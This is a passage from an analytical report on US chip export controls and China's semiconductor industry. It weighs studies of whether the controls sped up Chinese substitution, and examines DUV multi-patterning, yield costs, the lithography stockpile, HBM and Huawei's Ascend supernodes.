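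Allen also argues that Chinese progress does not follow the pattern of the controls. He cites a September 2024 review by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, which expected China to beat its 2015 goals in chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. He thinks the difficulty of making each product explains these differences better than the controls do. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American controls. Tesla helped train future rivals in electric cars by building up a Chinese supply chain that now provides more than 95 per cent of the parts for its Shanghai factory.

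These comparisons show that substitution can happen without controls, so American policy does not explain every Chinese advance. They are weaker evidence about chips, because solar cells are much simpler to make, as Allen acknowledges, and Chinese solar companies did not need to persuade domestic customers to give up a better foreign machine. The missed equipment goals also do not prove that the controls failed to speed up Chinese toolmakers. Ambitious official targets are poor forecasts of what would have happened without the controls, and progress might have been slower still.

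Allen's data on research spending, taken from the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, are more direct. Spending grew very quickly from 2015, both before and after the controls began, though percentage growth was somewhat slower after 2021. He suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese officials and customers more determined to buy local products, but left toolmakers free to get foreign help. In his view, that determination was already near its maximum by 2022, so the new rules added little to it and removed much of the help. He calls this explanation plausible, though the data cannot confirm it. The data also have a serious gap, because they leave out Huawei's tool subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts, and Huawei had the strongest reason to respond.

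### Did the controls change what private companies wanted?

Between 2006 and 2018, Beijing wanted Chinese fabs to use Chinese tools, but the fabs mostly cared about how well the tools worked. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy and two colleagues, argues that the controls brought the fabs' aims into line with Beijing's. It acknowledges that China had long sought to depend less on American technology, but says the restrictions significantly accelerated the effort and brought in groups that had been less committed to it.

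Their best example is chip design software. For a few weeks in 2025, the United States restricted all exports of it to China as leverage in trade negotiations. Beijing moved funding to local software companies and kept treating the work as urgent after Washington lifted the restriction. YMTC's 2019 effort also fits their argument, although the evidence comes from Allen, who draws a different conclusion. The company had operated under Made in China 2025 for years, but it assigned hundreds of people to replacing American products only after it saw what had happened to ZTE.

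Huawei also began to organise other companies. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chips. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Ren leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser, an expert quoted in the article, did not find that date credible for leading-edge chips. Even so, a network of that size seems unlikely to have formed if its members could have relied on foreign suppliers.

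Allen accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies want local equipment more, but he objects that wanting it is different from being able to make it. He also argues that selling to China would not have prevented the effort to make equipment locally. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and go on supporting its own shipyards, so the sales would not protect the American lead. The example works for a state that buys weapons, but less well for a phone maker or a commercial fab, which gains nothing from a worse local product as long as the foreign one is reliably available.

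Both sides accept that the state's effort was older than the controls and that the controls changed the behaviour of private buyers. They disagree about whether the gain from those buyers outweighed the loss of foreign help. The learning curve gives some support to Koren and colleagues, because a toolmaker can survive on subsidies but still needs customers to provide the volume and complaints it learns from. Allen's point about lost help is strongest for the most advanced tools, where a Chinese supplier has few other people to learn from. For older processes, where Chinese toolmakers already had usable products, the extra customers probably mattered more.

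If the controls only brought substitution forward, the share of the losses they caused (*f* in the previous section) depends on the period counted. Suppose, as in the table, that Chinese suppliers reach equal cost in year 8 with the controls and would have reached it in year 15 without them. Foreign companies lose sales to these suppliers from year 8 onwards. The controls caused all of those losses up to year 15 and none after that, since the suppliers would have been competitive by then anyway. By year 30, the controls account for about a third of the years of loss.

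### Measuring the response of Chinese companies

Economists have tried to measure the effect by comparing Chinese companies affected by a control with similar companies that were not. The best natural experiment comes from 2007, when the United States restricted exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. Exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a listed product was for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the removed ones. They followed both groups from 2000 to 2013 and measured how the gap between them changed after 2007.

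The rule cut imports of the controlled products from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, and imports from the whole world by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected companies' sales fell by only 3.4 per cent. They raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Applications in the controlled technologies rose by 65.1 per cent, and those in other fields by 41.6 per cent. Privately owned companies accounted for most of the response.

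The study also followed Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products to affected importers. Their related patent applications rose by 361 per cent. That is an extra 0.07 applications per company per year, or a rise from about two to about nine a year for every hundred companies. The increase is real but much too small to indicate a new industry. The records of who supplied whom began only in 2014, and the study projected those relationships back to before 2007. A company that was selling controlled products in 2014 may therefore be in the sample partly because it had innovated successfully in the meantime.

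The main result is less certain than its precise figures suggest. When each affected company was matched to a closely similar one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents was. A third method needed complete records for every company, so its sample was much smaller. Its estimates were similar in size, but many were no longer significant. Some of the extra research may also have come from Beijing's subsidies. Officials kept products on the list mainly for their military importance, and at about the same time China's 2006 plan was putting money into strategic technologies, which may have included the same products. The paper's adjustments for ownership, market concentration and tariffs would not remove that effect.

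Evidence on the Entity List looks very different. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, those with enough financial data. Its authors work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. They compared each group of newly listed companies with similar companies that were not on the list at the time. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 per cent lower and total assets 36 per cent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, although the five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020.

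The listed companies shrank but did not appear close to failure. There was no significant change in their profits or in their solvency ratio, which measures how well a company can meet its debts. They also cut staff more slowly than they lost sales. Keeping engineers may be more important than keeping revenue for a company trying to replace foreign technology.

The study probably overstates the loss to Chinese industry as a whole. Work can move out of a listed company, as it did when Huawei sold Honor, but the study's data do not show this. Customers may also switch from a listed company to an unlisted Chinese competitor. In both cases, the listed company's revenue falls and another Chinese company's rises. If the competitor is in the comparison group, the method counts the switch twice, once as a loss for the listed company and once as a gain for the comparison group. The study also understates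 the loss in one respect, because it includes only companies that reported at least three years of data after their listing. Those that closed soon after listing are missing, so the finding on solvency is partly a result of the sample selection.

### Reconciling more patents with lower revenue

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The 2007 rule took one group of inputs away from many ordinary importers, which could redesign a product or find another supplier. The Entity List can cut a company off from almost everything American and may also frighten its customers. A company that loses 3 per cent of its sales can afford a larger research department, but one that loses more than half will find it difficult unless the state pays or it is as rich as Huawei. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares present controls with those of the Cold War, describes Huawei as arguably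 stronger after its recovery, thanks to its own innovation and a wider range of products. On the figures from Albertson and colleagues, Huawei is an exception among listed companies, so its history is a poor guide to how a listing affects the others.

Findings on the Entity List conflict more sharply. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies, by Shen, Anwar, He, Hu and their respective co-authors, which found that listing raises research intensity, patenting or other measures of innovation. Some of the rise in research intensity may simply reflect lower sales, because the measure is usually research spending divided by sales. If a company's sales fall by 58 per cent and it cuts its research budget by 30 per cent, its research intensity rises by two-thirds even though it spends less on research. Patent counts do not have this problem. Albertson and colleagues found that the value of listed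 companies' intangible assets, such as patents and licences, fell sharply and began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest that new patents explain the recovery, but their data do not show what the assets were.

Patents measure capability only indirectly. A patent certifies that an idea is new, but a fab needs a machine that runs for months and spoils very few wafers. Much of the knowledge needed to build one consists of settings, materials and repair routines that companies keep secret. Chinese patent totals also include utility models, a lesser kind of patent that the patent office grants without fully examining whether the idea is new. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this last problem by counting only invention patents that the office later granted, and these also rose after 2007. That makes it less likely that the affected companies were filing worthless applications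 or copying foreign ones. It does not show that their products became good substitutes, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in productivity.

Chinese patents have drawn increasingly on Chinese science since 2000. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, traced the ideas in 6.4 million Chinese patents by finding earlier scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1 per cent of the matches and American papers for 32 per cent. By 2025 the Chinese share was 26 per cent and the American share 17 per cent. The Chinese share overtook the American share in 2021, before the country-wide chip controls. By 2025 it was also ahead in semiconductors and AI, but the United States kept a small lead in high-performance computing.

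Some of the change may reflect how much Chinese scientists now publish. If they write far more papers on every subject, more of the matching papers will be Chinese even if inventors have not changed where they get their ideas. Chen and Esposito also looked at where each phrase first appeared. For ideas more than ten years old, 41 per cent came from the United States and 3 per cent from China. For newer ideas, China's share rose from 7 per cent in 2000 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 per cent. This is better evidence of original work, although a new phrase is not necessarily an important idea.

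The study supports Allen's view that China was already becoming less dependent, but it does not test the effect of the controls. The trend began two decades before them, so it cannot be mainly their result. The study also concerns scientific ideas, which anyone can read in a journal, while the controls restrict machines and chips, so a Chinese engineer can use the published physics of EUV light without having an EUV machine.

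None of this research shows how much faster China's chip industry has grown because of the controls. The 2007 study gives the strongest evidence that losing an import can lead Chinese companies to do more research, but it concerns an older and much milder rule that left them free to buy other advanced products and hire foreign experts. The Entity List study covers the present period but measures the size of individual companies, and an industry can advance while its best-known companies shrink. Together, the two studies make it hard to believe that the controls had no effect on substitution.

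### Can a control be too strict?

If losing foreign suppliers helps domestic ones learn, a tighter control might help the target more than a looser one. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues with this result. In the model, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The best policy in the model lies between the two, with carefully chosen enforcement and manageable compliance costs for companies.

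The learning curve can explain such a result. Suppose an entrant's cost is three times the incumbent's, the market buys ten times as much each year as the entrant had produced when the control began, and the entrant sells only where the control has removed the incumbent. If the control closes a tenth of the market, the entrant's cost after ten years is still nearly 40 per cent above the incumbent's present cost. If it closes half the market, the entrant matches the incumbent's present cost in about six years. A government that wanted to keep the entrant weak would close only the part of the market that mattered most for security.

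Other models support the controls. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other chooses its best response. The United States moves first and uses its current dominance in chips to force costly choices on China. Results like this depend largely on the assumed cost and speed of China's response. A model will support strict controls if it assumes China needs decades to build a substitute, but may not if it assumes eight years. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) expect restrictions to strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain free of American parts, but think doing so would be extremely difficult.

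Allen reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Yoon and colleagues. He argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, because they persuade China to replace American suppliers while still letting it buy much of what it needs. The disagreement is about how buyers respond. In the model with a tenth or half of the market closed, the entrant gains only the orders that the control blocks. If buyers respond instead to the threat of being cut off, a small control can move nearly as many orders as a large one. The behaviour of YMTC and South Korea in 2019 suggests that the threat causes much of the substitution, at least once a government has shown that it might cut a country off.

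This affects how much additional substitution to expect from any further control. If the actions of 2018 to 2020 had already convinced Chinese companies that American supply was unreliable, those actions caused a large part of any later acceleration in substitution, and each new rule adds less. The argument is strongest for products that Chinese buyers already expected to lose. It is much weaker for products they thought were safe, as many of them probably thought chip design software was until 2025.

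## Making chips without foreign tools

Chinese fabs have had no access to EUV machines since 2019, so they make their most advanced chips with older DUV machines, nearly all from ASML. This gives China some advanced chips now, but leaves it dependent on foreign companies for the machines, the parts that keep them running and several other inputs. News of Chinese progress is easy to misread because headlines often use "breakthrough" whether a machine is a laboratory prototype, on trial in a fab or in round-the-clock commercial production.

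### How DUV machines print 7-nanometre chips

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k reflects the quality of the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The film of water in an immersion DUV machine raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35.

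Chinese fabs own more of ASML's NXT:1980i than of any other immersion lithography machine. It has a half-pitch of 38 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, so the finest lines it can print in one exposure repeat every 76 nanometres. The finest lines in a 7-nanometre-class chip repeat about every 30 to 40 nanometres, too close together for a single DUV exposure.

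In the simplest form of multi-patterning, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a fresh light-sensitive coating and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Patterns from two NXT:1980i machines can be misaligned by about 2.5 nanometres. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide, that error is an eighth of the gap's width.

Another method avoids some of the alignment problem. The fab prints one set of lines, coats them with a thin film and etches away everything except the film on the two sides of each line. Each printed line leaves two finer ones, and a second round leaves four. The fab still needs extra exposures to cut these lines to length, and each round adds deposition and etching steps. Working without EUV machines therefore increases demand for etching and deposition tools, which Chinese companies are much better at making than lithography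 machines.

### What a lower yield costs

Each extra step is another chance to damage the wafer. A simple model of yield, the share of chips that work, assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−chip area × defect density)

SemiAnalysis estimates the defect density of SMIC's 7-nanometre process at about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. That is about double the defect density of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. The table applies the model to a phone-sized chip of 1 square centimetre and an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, assuming that a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 640 of the small chips or 90 of the large ones.

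| Defects per square centimetre | Yield, small chip | Cost per working small chip | Yield, large chip | Cost per working large chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 93% | $17 | 66% | $169 |
| 0.14 | 87% | $18 | 43% | $257 |
| 0.28 | 76% | $21 | 19% | $596 |

Doubling the defect density from 0.07 to 0.14 per square centimetre raises the cost of the small chip by about 7 per cent and that of the large one by about 50 per cent. If each added exposure contributes 0.005 defects per square centimetre, it lowers the large chip's yield by 3 per cent, and 14 added exposures are enough to double the defect density. If the extra machine time also raises the wafer price to $13,000, a working AI chip costs $335, almost twice the original $169.

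More chips are lost in packaging, where Huawei joins two large dies (the bare pieces of silicon) to make its Ascend 910C accelerator. About 75 per cent of these chips survived packaging, according to CSIS's industry sources, cited in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At $257 per working die, the dies for each finished chip therefore cost about $686 including packaging losses, but excluding any memory lost in the same package.

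Real yields may be lower than estimates based on defect density, because a chip with no defects can still be too slow or use too much power. American Affairs describes SMIC's yields on Huawei's designs as low and inconsistent, because the company pushes its ASML machines beyond their intended use. Low yields make each chip more expensive, but a buyer who cannot get a foreign chip, or has a subsidy, can afford to pay double. Low yields probably do more harm by wasting the capacity of machines that China cannot easily replace.

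### How much SMIC produces

SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips for commercial products. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that the company ran tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die on its N+2 (roughly 7-nanometre) and N+3 (roughly 6-nanometre) processes. At the yield in the table, 30,000 wafers would give about 1.2 million working dies. SMIC also made the Kirin 9030 Pro for a Huawei flagship phone. It was the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, but SemiAnalysis put its performance on a par with that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

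American supporters of tighter controls disagree about the scale of this production. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write that China's DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A report from the same spring by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that SMIC has yet to produce advanced logic chips in volume. Fedasiuk and Torres are estimating capacity, not actual output. The committee's statement is too strong if taken literally, since its own report describes Chinese fabs sustaining 7-nanometre production for phones and AI chips. Its claim that China cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale is better supported.

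SMIC's total capacity is a poor measure of its advanced output because it covers every process the company runs, old and new. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts total capacity at the equivalent of about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. Huawei's accelerator sales are also a poor measure of SMIC's advanced output, because TSMC made nearly three million of the dies for a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei.

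### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026 Reuters, citing one unnamed source, named Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times). A day earlier The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that the maker planned to build about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the established state lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei.

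Five machines is a small number to call "mass production". ASML ships about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Chinese machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT (Changxin Memory Technologies) for validation, and their maker has published no figures for speed or alignment. *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, gives a higher figure of up to 12 scanners, which Yuliangsheng hopes to build by the end of 2026. Since Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share an address, the two plans may count some of the same machines.

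The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine with an ASML model that went on sale in 2008. SMIC has tested Yuliangsheng's machine on a 28-nanometre process and has used multiple exposures to make 7-nanometre chips, according to udn's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese summary of a later Financial Times report. The machine may need several more years of testing and adjustment to match the productivity of ASML's equivalent. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*, it could be used in a 28-nanometre process by 2027 at best, and China will need a redesigned scanner to go below 10 nanometres.

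The machine also relies on foreign parts, although it is labelled as Chinese. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that it contains Zeiss lenses of a kind the German company sells only to ASML. People in the industry told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng may have found them on China's second-hand market. That source could supply a few trial machines but probably not 20 new ones a year. Huawei has invested in one company developing replacement lenses and another developing a light source. Many other critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have held output for 2026 to about five machines.

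Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no fab has put it to use, and state media deleted a claim that the company had developed it. SMEE's best machine in production prints at 90 nanometres. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, the company has only 4 per cent of the world market even in its strongest product line, i-line equipment, which prints much older kinds of chips.

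China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, part of a Huawei-coordinated programme with more than 3,000 researchers. The prototype generates EUV light, but by mid-2026 it had not exposed a wafer. A former ASML engineer, Lin Nan, leads a group whose light source converts 3.42 per cent of its laser energy into usable light, while commercial use requires about 5.5 per cent. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with a different design, compared with 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With a weaker source, each exposure takes longer and the machine prints fewer wafers. Even with an adequate source, China would still have to develop the mirrors and the wafer stage and spend years making the machine reliable.

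The Center for a New American Security considers older DUV tools a greater risk than this prototype, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). That seems right for the next few years, because those tools are already making AI chips.

### The three-year stockpile

Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have reportedly bought enough ASML DUV lithography machines for three years of growth, which would let them keep expanding while domestic machines improve. The claim comes from a single Financial Times report, which outlets in several languages repeated in September 2026. It is not evidence of a national stockpile of tools and spare parts, and it does not cover SMIC, which makes the AI chips. The three-year estimate also depends on the companies' own plans. YMTC wants to double its output, according to Hardwareluxx's *China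 hortet ASML-Technik*, and its supply of machines would last longer if it grew more slowly.

Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, former US officials now at the Center for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, published an industry-wide estimate on 26 September. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. That total includes any machines since retired or re-exported. About 270 of the 343 were NXT:1980i machines, which can make 7-nanometre chips. Roughly 90 of these arrived in 2024 and 89 in 2025, after the Dutch government had restricted better models.

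Tom's Hardware found the total plausible but some of the other estimates questionable. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so China would have taken nearly 70 per cent of them. ASML's accounts confirm that China was an unusually large customer in those years, but they do not list machines by model and country. If the estimate is right, Aishengna's planned output for 2027 is less than a quarter of what Chinese fabs were importing each year.

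Brown and Khan also estimate that one NXT:1980i scanner could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C chips a year in a fab with enough other equipment. US officials put Huawei's maximum output of advanced AI chips in 2025 at about 200,000, which would need only two scanners at that rate. The estimate per scanner may be much too high. But many of the machines make memory or older chips, and shortages of other tools, low yields or a lack of HBM may limit AI chip output before lithography does.

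A fab that has stockpiled machines still depends on its suppliers for parts, software updates and skilled engineers. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to ban such servicing. A servicing ban would affect machines already in use, so it could reduce chip output much sooner than a ban on new tools, which may take about five years to do so. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying used parts. They have even upgraded older ASML machines this way, so it is uncertain how quickly a ban would hurt them.

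The stockpile also slows the development of Chinese machines, because CXMT and YMTC can expand for now with proven ASML equipment. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, thinks US controls may push fabs to work more closely with local toolmakers, whose machines could then improve faster than outsiders expect. A complete ban on DUV sales would limit Chinese output in the years after the stockpile runs out, but it would also lead fabs to use Chinese scanners more in production, which those scanners have lacked so far.

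### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have made their largest gains in etching, which removes material from the wafer, and deposition, which adds thin films to it. Domestic companies supplied 40 per cent of the Chinese market for these tools in 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The tools sell in volume to repeat customers. Naura became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by sales that year. On SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, it reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces, which heat wafers to grow or alter layers.

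Demand for Chinese chipmaking equipment continued to grow in 2026. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports record orders for etching, deposition, cleaning and electroplating tools, many of them for advanced memory, logic chips and packaging. The toolmakers may be slow to turn those orders into revenue because they are waiting for components.

Inspection tools, which find defects and measure whether layers line up, are further behind, with a domestic share of 25 per cent. A fab improves its yield by finding which steps cause faults, so poor inspection slows progress at every other step. Multi-patterning makes the problem worse because it adds steps to check and leaves less room for error.

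Across all types of equipment, the domestic share of spending rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above Beijing's target of 30 per cent. It had been 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened. The spending share does not show that China can equip 35 per cent of an advanced fab, and CSIS thinks the recent gains were probably at mature nodes. Part of the rise may also reflect lower spending on foreign tools after a record year in 2024. But for that to explain the whole rise, total spending would have had to fall by almost 30 per cent, and AMEC's revenue grew by more than 30 per cent in 2025, so much of the rise probably came from higher sales of Chinese tools.

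Government rules now guarantee some of this demand. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity in China have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, Tom's Hardware reports. A fab can meet that requirement and still import all of its lithography equipment, which takes nearly 25 per cent of world spending on chip equipment, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. If the fab spends the same share on lithography, about two-thirds of its remaining equipment spending must go to domestic suppliers. That is well above their present share even in etching and deposition, so fabs on mature nodes will find the rule much easier to meet than advanced fabs will.

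China's domestic share in lithography was 18 per cent in 2025, and most of that was equipment for older chips and packaging. A supply chain executive who works with major Chinese chipmakers told Nikkei that local lithography was "still a blank spot".

### Materials and design software

Before each exposure, a fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the kind that immersion DUV machines use, according to James. Most of the rest comes from Japan. Photoresist usually keeps for only months, so a fab cannot stockpile it the way it can stockpile machines. Japan could therefore disrupt Chinese production faster by withholding photoresist than by withholding new tools, although it would also lose the sales.

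Progress on silicon wafers is mixed. National Silicon Industry Group says that its 300-millimetre silicon-on-insulator wafers, which have a buried insulating layer, are entering production and market validation, meaning that customers are still testing them. TrendForce reports that early in 2026, leaders of the Chinese chip industry named three areas in which the United States was holding the country back: silicon wafers, design software and chipmaking equipment. They also called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation.

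Chinese chip designers still rely on foreign software. Beijing supports domestic alternatives from Empyrean and Primarius, and the third round of its Big Fund is moving money towards design software and lithography. Software is easier to copy and distribute than a machine, but design software must predict how a circuit will behave on a particular fab's process, which takes detailed measurements from that fab. Chinese software companies can collect this data from SMIC's advanced processes, but far fewer designs pass through them than through TSMC's.

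### High-bandwidth memory

HBM may be the most serious shortage in Chinese AI chip production. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in spring 2026 that CXMT had not begun mass-producing HBM, which left China with virtually no domestic supply. Yet CXMT makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers build HBM.

Stacking DRAM dies to make HBM is difficult because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. If each die in an eight-die stack has a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, 92 per cent of the stacks work. At 95 per cent, 66 per cent work, and at 90 per cent, only 43 per cent do. A company that has made good DRAM for years can therefore still lose most of its HBM.

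The lack of EUV machines is not the main obstacle to making HBM in China, at least for older generations. Brown and Khan say that the NXT:1980i can print the memory dies for HBM2 and HBM2e, though Nvidia's H100 already used the next generation in 2022. CXMT also has enough machines for the next three years. Its remaining problems are mostly in drilling, thinning, bonding and testing the dies, and practice seems more likely to solve these than the lack of an EUV machine. China could plausibly make older HBM in volume well before it makes competitive scanners. Producing samples would not be enough, because each Ascend package needs several stacks and the memory in a failed package is lost.

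### Why tools take longest to replace

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants stricter controls, concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking tools, imported HBM, foreign cloud computing and capabilities taken from American models. The evidence on scanners, photoresist and HBM largely supports the hardware part of this conclusion. The conclusion fits etching and deposition less well, since Chinese suppliers already have a large market there. China's present dependence also does not show how long it will last, and lithography differs from the other inputs in this respect.

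A lithography machine needs its own supply chain. The lens, light source and wafer stage each require an industry that few countries have. Lin Qingyuan says a prototype is not enough and that Chinese developers must improve the equipment together with thousands of suppliers and customers. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote in July that building a handful of machines was very different from building machines for high-volume manufacturing, which must maintain their yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

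Toolmakers also have few units to learn from. SMIC produces thousands of wafers a month and can adjust its process after each batch, but Aishengna will have built only about 25 machines by the end of 2027 if it meets its plan. Replacing a scanner can require retuning the recipes for many other steps, so a fab that already makes good chips on ASML machines risks losing yield when it switches.

Published dates for Chinese progress refer to very different milestones:

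| Who gave the estimate, and when | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, September 2025 | SMIC integrates Yuliangsheng's DUV scanner into production | From 2027 |
| Beijing's target, as Reuters reported in December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources, December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Zhejiang provincial government, January 2026 | Design and manufacture of chips and equipment at 7 to 3 nanometres | Within five years |
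| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Immersion DUV machines at commercial scale | Mid-2030s |
| UBS, relayed in September 2026 | EUV technology | About ten years behind ASML |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that China cannot expand 7-nanometre production without either better domestic DUV machines or imports that the Dutch government controls. News of Aishengna's machines came a month later, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, treated the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters. But five machines that still need testing are far from commercial scale. The forecast's dates would look much too late if Aishengna delivered its 20 machines in 2027 and fabs used them for volume production.

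Official targets deserve less weight than the other estimates. China is at least a year behind its 2015 roadmap on immersion DUV machines, and fabs are still testing them. A laboratory could also meet the 2028 target for EUV by making a small number of working chips at enormous cost.

ASML's history suggests how long the remaining work might take. It delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first commercial electronics made with the technology to 2019. If China also took 13 years from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that stage in 2038. Chinese engineers may be faster because they know that the design works and have former ASML staff and parts from older ASML machines. But they may be slower because, unlike ASML, they can't buy the best components from anywhere in the world.

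China seems unlikely to produce chips in volume with Chinese-made EUV machines before the mid-2030s, but Chinese-made DUV machines could plausibly contribute to mature production around the end of this decade. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, the number of advanced chips China can make will depend mainly on the ASML machines it already has and whether it can keep them running.

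## Chinese AI processors and the computing power they supply

Huawei designs the most widely used Chinese AI accelerators, the Ascend series. Its main domestic rivals are Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Chinese accelerators perform far fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's best, so Huawei and others join large numbers of them into single systems. This lets China build powerful data centres, but it requires many chips, which China is short of.

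### Linking many weaker chips

In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said he expected Chinese process nodes to lag for a relatively long time. Huawei responded with the SuperPoD, or supernode, a group of chips connected so closely that a program can treat them as one computer. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC* (2026) reports that ZTE, Sugon, Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies have launched similar systems.

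Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910C AI accelerators. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the basic unit as a node with eight accelerators, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips that pass data between them. Twelve racks hold the 48 nodes, and a second layer of switches connects the nodes, according to *StrataCL* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI counts 16 racks in the whole system, so four contain no accelerators.

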